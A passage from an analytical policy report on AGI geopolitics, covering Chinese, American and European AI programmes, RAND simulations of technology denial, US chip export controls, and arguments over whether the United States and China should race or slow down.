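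The guidelines don't define penetration. A phone with an AI assistant might count as much as a redesigned production line, so China could meet the targets without becoming much more productive. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 is more concrete about industry. It directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This matches the CNAS finding that AGI is not a formal national goal in China. Robot installations rose by 20% in 2025, but little of that increase can be due to AI Plus, because the guidelines came out more than halfway through the year.

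The American programme is about research. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), an executive order of 24 November, put the Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI. The department must bring its resources together on one secure platform (House Republican Policy Committee, *Launching the Genesis Mission*). It can draw on 17 national laboratories (American Nuclear Society, *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*). The plan is to train AI on the government's scientific data and have agents test hypotheses. The order also calls for a review of the laboratories' robotic facilities, which could relieve the shortage of experiments that would hold back an AI scientist.

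The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). That is growth of about 7% a year, far below the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects in biology, so the government is evidently not planning for the kind of AGI he describes.

So far the programme has produced more preparation than scientific results. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in commitments from partners and the first projects it had selected. It also demonstrated the platform that day, after several delays, but FedScoop (2026) reports that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. It is also unclear how much of the programme's money is new, since Lockwood finds that some of the funding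 labelled as Genesis predates it. The $800 million is small by the AI industry's standards, since Anthropic spent eleven times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

### Europe

In a report published by RAND Europe in December 2025, Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe isn't adequately prepared for AGI. They find the EU behind the United States and China on most of what it takes to develop AI. European start-ups received about 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024, and many of the best European researchers move to the United States. Industrial electricity in Europe cost more than two and a half times as much as in the United States in 2023, and approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average.

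Current plans would not close the gap in compute. The EU wants to build up to five "AI gigafactories", large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million chips by the end of 2025.

Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML. The Dutch government, under American pressure, already blocks exports of the company's most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could use similar controls against the United States, because ASML gets vital laser technology from its American division and Europe relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy. Tighter restrictions on China might lead it to retaliate and work harder on its own machines. Export licensing is also mostly up to national governments, so the EU can't act quickly as a bloc.

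Europe also has some influence through its market of 440 million consumers. The EU could, for example, demand guaranteed access to the best models as a condition of doing business there. That works as long as American companies need European customers and Washington lets them sell, which it might not do if it regarded AGI as a weapon.

The report recommends only that the president of the European Commission order another report, on preparing for AGI. It also says little about Europe's strength in manufacturing. European industry produces nearly as much as American industry and installs more robots, but Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that EU robot installations fell by 11% in 2025. AI adoption looks better. Negele and colleagues put it at 13.5% of firms in 2024, and Eurostat's next survey found 20%.

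### Which holdings matter under each position

If AGI is decisive by itself, models and compute matter most, and the United States is well ahead in both. Even if China stole the leading model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of it, because it has 72% of the world's compute and China has about 10%. Taiwan and the Netherlands would also matter because they determine who gets the chips. Chinese steelworks and robots would matter little unless the contest lasted long enough for China to use them.

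If the advantage goes to those who adopt and build, the rows for manufacturing, engineers and use by firms matter most. China leads in the first two by a wide margin. The United States probably leads in using AI in offices and services, which make up most of a rich economy. Europe and Japan would also be serious competitors if they could buy AGI.

If AGI would build its own industry, a country's advantage depends on how much of the right industry it starts with and how long it has AGI to itself. Suppose the United States got AGI now and doubled its robot installations every year from their 2025 level, while China's grew by 10% a year. The United States would need nearly four years to install as many robots a year as China, while its lead in AI is four to seven months. If the EU, Japan and South Korea joined the United States and doubled their installations too, the group would start with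 about 165,000 robots a year and match China in about 15 months.

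## What each view implies for competition between states

Governments have to choose a policy before anyone knows which of the three positions is right. They can try to reach AGI first and hold their rivals back, concentrate on training people and adopting AI, or secure the factories, electricity and supplies that AGI would need. They can partly combine these policies, but some conflict. For example, a government that keeps its best AI secret can't also spread it through the economy.

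### Racing and denial

If a lead in AGI is decisive by itself, getting there first matters more than anything else. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a government that believes this should prioritise not slowing down its own developers and trying to slow down everyone else's. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

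The case for racing depends on four assumptions, which are that AGI is feasible soon, that being the only country with it would be decisive, that a country's security depends on who has it, and that another country is racing too. The last assumption is doubtful as long as AGI isn't a formal national goal in China, but an American crash programme could lead China to race.

If the lead is not decisive, reaching AGI first does not end the race. A government that raced will have paid for enormous training runs whose results rivals copy within months. It will probably have cut corners on safety, and it may have frightened a rival into attacking. Supporters of racing can answer that even a small chance of foreign domination justifies a large expense. That would be a good argument if racing only cost money, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it makes several catastrophes more likely, including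 a preventive war and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. Some supporters also argue that slowing down would slow safety research, because researchers need to study the most advanced models. This is a stronger reason to build such models than to build them quickly.

A government could also hold rivals back by threatening the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The two countries also wouldn't know when to strike, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack.

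### RAND's simulated interventions

Sytsma used the model of two competing blocs to test whether denial works once one bloc has a lead. In these tests the follower acts against the leader, so they don't simulate American export controls on China. Each test takes a run that would otherwise end in a 100-fold income gap. The follower intervenes when the leader's income reaches five times its own and continues for the rest of the 20 years.

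"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers to limit how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows the medium version of each, using the same letters as the earlier description of the model.

| What changes | Full-stack denial | Ecosystem containment |
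|---|---|---|
| Learning from use (p) | −20% | −10% |
| Better AI gets used more (q) | no change | −20% |
| Income buys hardware (m) | −20% | no change |
| Speed at which the technology gap closes (a) | +0.04 | no change |
| Speed at which the gap in use closes (b) | no change | +0.02 |
| Speed at which the hardware gap closes (c) | +0.02 | no change |
| Drag on AI use when hardware is scarce | +40% | no change |

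The weak version makes these changes half as large, and the strong version makes them one and a half times as large. The results depend mainly on whether the leader's technology reinforces itself, as it might if AI automated AI research. In the next table, "avoided" means the gap stays below 100-fold for the full 20 years, and the delay is the average for runs in which the gap still reaches 100-fold.

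| Intervention | Self-reinforcing: avoided | Delay (years) | Final gap under 50-fold | Other runs: avoided | Delay (years) | Final gap under 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 | 0.7% | 30.1% | 2.6 | 21.7% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 | 3.9% | 67.5% | 4.9 | 60.2% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 | 8.0% | 92.8% | 6.9 | 85.5% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0.4 | 0.0% |
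| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 14.5% | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 | 0.0% | 19.3% | 1.3 | 8.4% |

The earlier "flywheel" example shows why denial can work so well. When hardware was scarce, the gaps in that example doubled every four and a half years. Medium denial weakens several links in the loop at once, which lengthens the doubling time to more than 12 years, and strong denial almost stops the growth. Self-reinforcing technology is much harder to slow. If the technology gap feeds its own growth at a rate of 0.25 a year, medium denial reduces that rate only to 0.21, so the time the gap takes to double by itself rises from 2.8 years to 3.3.

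The impressive results come from the 4% of 100-fold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology. Across all the 100-fold gaps, medium denial avoids only about 9% of them. That average depends on how likely self-reinforcing technology is. Someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance, instead of the five-in-eight chance the simulations assume, would expect medium denial to avoid about 30%.

Starting denial earlier helps. Against self-reinforcing technology, strong denial avoids about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it starts early, roughly twice as many as when the follower waits for a fivefold gap. Against slower technology, weak and medium denial also lose some of their effect if the follower delays, but strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starts. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This seems overstated for slower technology, where denial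 that starts at a fivefold gap succeeds 30% of the time if it is weak and 93% if it is strong.

Sytsma tested the interventions only on runs that were going to end in a 100-fold gap. A real follower wouldn't know at the start whether the gap would grow that large, and in a fifth of all the simulations the lead faded by itself. A government that always acted early would therefore sometimes start a trade war over a temporary lead, which the tests don't account for. A government that waited might have a fifth of the leader's income and little left to withhold from it, unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as China's rare-earth magnets.

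### Export controls as a test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This is a case of the leading state denying technology to a rival. In Sytsma's model, the controls would work by making the gaps in technology and hardware close more slowly. They don't cover published research or open-weight models, and they don't restrict China's steelworks or robots.

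Export controls have probably delayed Chinese chipmaking by years and left China with far less AI compute than the United States, yet Chinese models are only months behind. People who think adoption matters most can say that copying makes up for a shortage of chips. Those who think AGI would be decisive can answer that the extra chips will matter much more once AI does most AI research. Both explanations fit the evidence so far. Nobody knows how far behind, or ahead, Chinese developers would be without the controls.

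The test is also a poor one because Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips and renting them in other countries. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

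On 16 November 2026 the American government tried to close this gap. Its rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If 64 such chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, a company could still rent enough to run 11 copies, but far too few to train a leading model.

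The rule could therefore be a better test. If the Chinese lag grows during 2027, a shortage of compute may be the reason, though its effect will be hard to separate from that of the new obstacles to distillation.

The controls may also have hastened some of what they were meant to prevent. Customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei, and Chinese developers have more reason to get the most out of each chip. Some of this would have happened anyway, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. China's retaliation is easier to link to the controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened them, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and optical equipment. If AGI would need to build its own industry, such retaliation could harm the United States more than the controls help it.

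### Adopting, training and building

If advantage goes to those who adopt and build, a government should spend less on reaching AGI first and more on putting existing AI to use. It could fund the community colleges and certificates that Ding recommends, approve AI for government use faster, and help small firms reorganise. It should also keep several AI suppliers available, since firms can't adopt AI if no one will sell it to them.

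The policy fails badly if a rival gets AGI first, keeps it secret and can use it to gain a decisive advantage within months. Less seriously, AGI might soon do the work of the newly trained engineers. But much of the money would still be well spent, because better-run hospitals and factories would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

A government that expects AGI to build its own industry should prepare before AGI arrives, because many factories take longer to build than a lead in AI has lasted. In Binder's calculations, energy production takes far longer to expand than machinery, so the government would do better to start with power stations and transformers than to stockpile ordinary machine tools. It should also find a second source for parts that only one country makes, as the West is trying to do for rare-earth magnets.

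If AGI comes late, or is never able to run a factory, a country that built up its industry in preparation will have paid for spare capacity and expensive local suppliers. It would still be able to sell the extra electricity, but a subsidised plant making today's robots might be obsolete before AGI could use it.

### Countries with industry but no leading laboratory

Germany, Japan and South Korea have excellent factories but no AI laboratory close to the frontier. If AGI is decisive by itself, their industry would offer little protection, and they would depend on how the leader treated them. They would have to bargain early, while the leader still needed Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory or Japanese robots. Threatening to withhold these would be risky for countries that rely on the United States for defence.

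If AGI is for sale, countries with factories and skilled workers but no AGI of their own are in a strong position, because they can buy it and use it in their existing factories. They are also well placed at the start of an industrial explosion, since an AI without a body would need their machines and workers. That advantage might last only until the leading AGI country had built enough factories of its own, so they would do best to trade the use of their machines and workers for lasting access to AGI or a share in owning it.

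The United States and China both want other countries to use their AI systems. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has offered developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil and India. A cautious government could rent the best American model and keep an open one, which nobody can switch off, as a backup.

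The contest over chips also affects countries that have no laboratory. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the American government thinks traders there are more likely to divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report what they do with the chips. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre in Malaysia may therefore face more delays than an American company building one there.

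### Plans for several possible futures

Some strategists want policies that would be worthwhile whichever view is right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than win a race to it. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, but they don't propose restricting the pace of progress. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once they had weapons that could survive one.

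Rideout could be useful even if AGI gives no decisive advantage, since better protection against hackers and a supply of spare electrical transformers have other uses. It would also weaken the motive for racing, because a country that can withstand a rival's temporary lead has less reason to panic about it. However, the country's defences would have to survive that lead, and they might not if the rival's superintelligence went unmatched for years.

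Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask three questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a while, whether catching up will be hard or easy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers give eight possible worlds, each with its own advice for Washington.

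| Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and tighten chip controls as far as possible |
| Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and go more slowly where safety requires it |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep up at the frontier and strengthen cyber, biological and military defences |
| Yes | Easy | No | Use a short lead to build defences, and invest in robots and manufacturing |
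| No | Hard | Yes | Invest in research and industry and spread AI at home and abroad |
| No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead to make AI safe and share its benefits |
| No | Easy | Yes | Spread American AI abroad, perhaps as open models |
| No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the usual choice worldwide |

Export controls are most useful when it is hard for China to catch up. They are almost useless if catching up is easy because China has good chips of its own, but they may still slow China down if it is easy because of theft or distillation. If AI progress levels off and China can quickly copy American technology, controls may even make it harder to sell American systems abroad.

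Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to test every policy against the world they think most likely, hedge against the worst of the others, and know which policies they could reverse. Computing power, energy, manufacturing, research, talent, allies and risk management are valuable in most of the worlds. This is sensible, but such a long list doesn't help much in deciding what to cut.

The grid also omits how fast AGI could build industry, the point on which the second and third positions differ. A two-year lead in superintelligence would be worth far more if new factories took four months to build than if they took four years, but both cases fall in the same row.

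### Who would agree to slow down?

A government's willingness to slow down depends partly on how likely it thinks a decisive advantage is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with the numbers in the middle column below, where higher is better. The right-hand column adds invented numbers for a world in which AGI isn't decisive. In that world, coming second is not a disaster, and racing has little benefit and causes more accidents.

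| What the two countries do | Value to one country if AGI is decisive | Value if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows down alone | 0 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, a government will race if it puts the chance of a decisive advantage above one in three and slow down if it puts the chance below one in five, regardless of what its rival does. Between those values, it will do what it expects the rival to do, so a believable promise from the rival could be enough to stop the race. Above one in three, an agreement would need inspections and penalties.

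*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model of the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

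Some companies have called for a slower pace. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Their companies promised only to admit the evaluators, which doesn't require either company to fall behind a competitor.

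*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. A country would lose very little by doing this if adoption decides who gains. But if the first AGI is decisive, the country could lose everything unless it was far enough ahead or its rivals did the same. Some people who favour pacing also want strict chip controls, partly because a longer lead leaves more time for caution.

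The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow down. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

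The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its new chip rule. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

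These measures could keep an accident or false alarm from turning into a war, which would be valuable on any of the three views. They don't limit how fast either country develops AI, so a government can accept them and still believe that whoever gets AGI first will win. At the summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran.

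Sullivan and Feldman expect a deal on restraint to be most fragile when superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard, because a country could gain so much by breaking the deal. They think agreement would be easier if superintelligence were easy to copy, since both governments would then fear that terrorists or rogue states might get it too.
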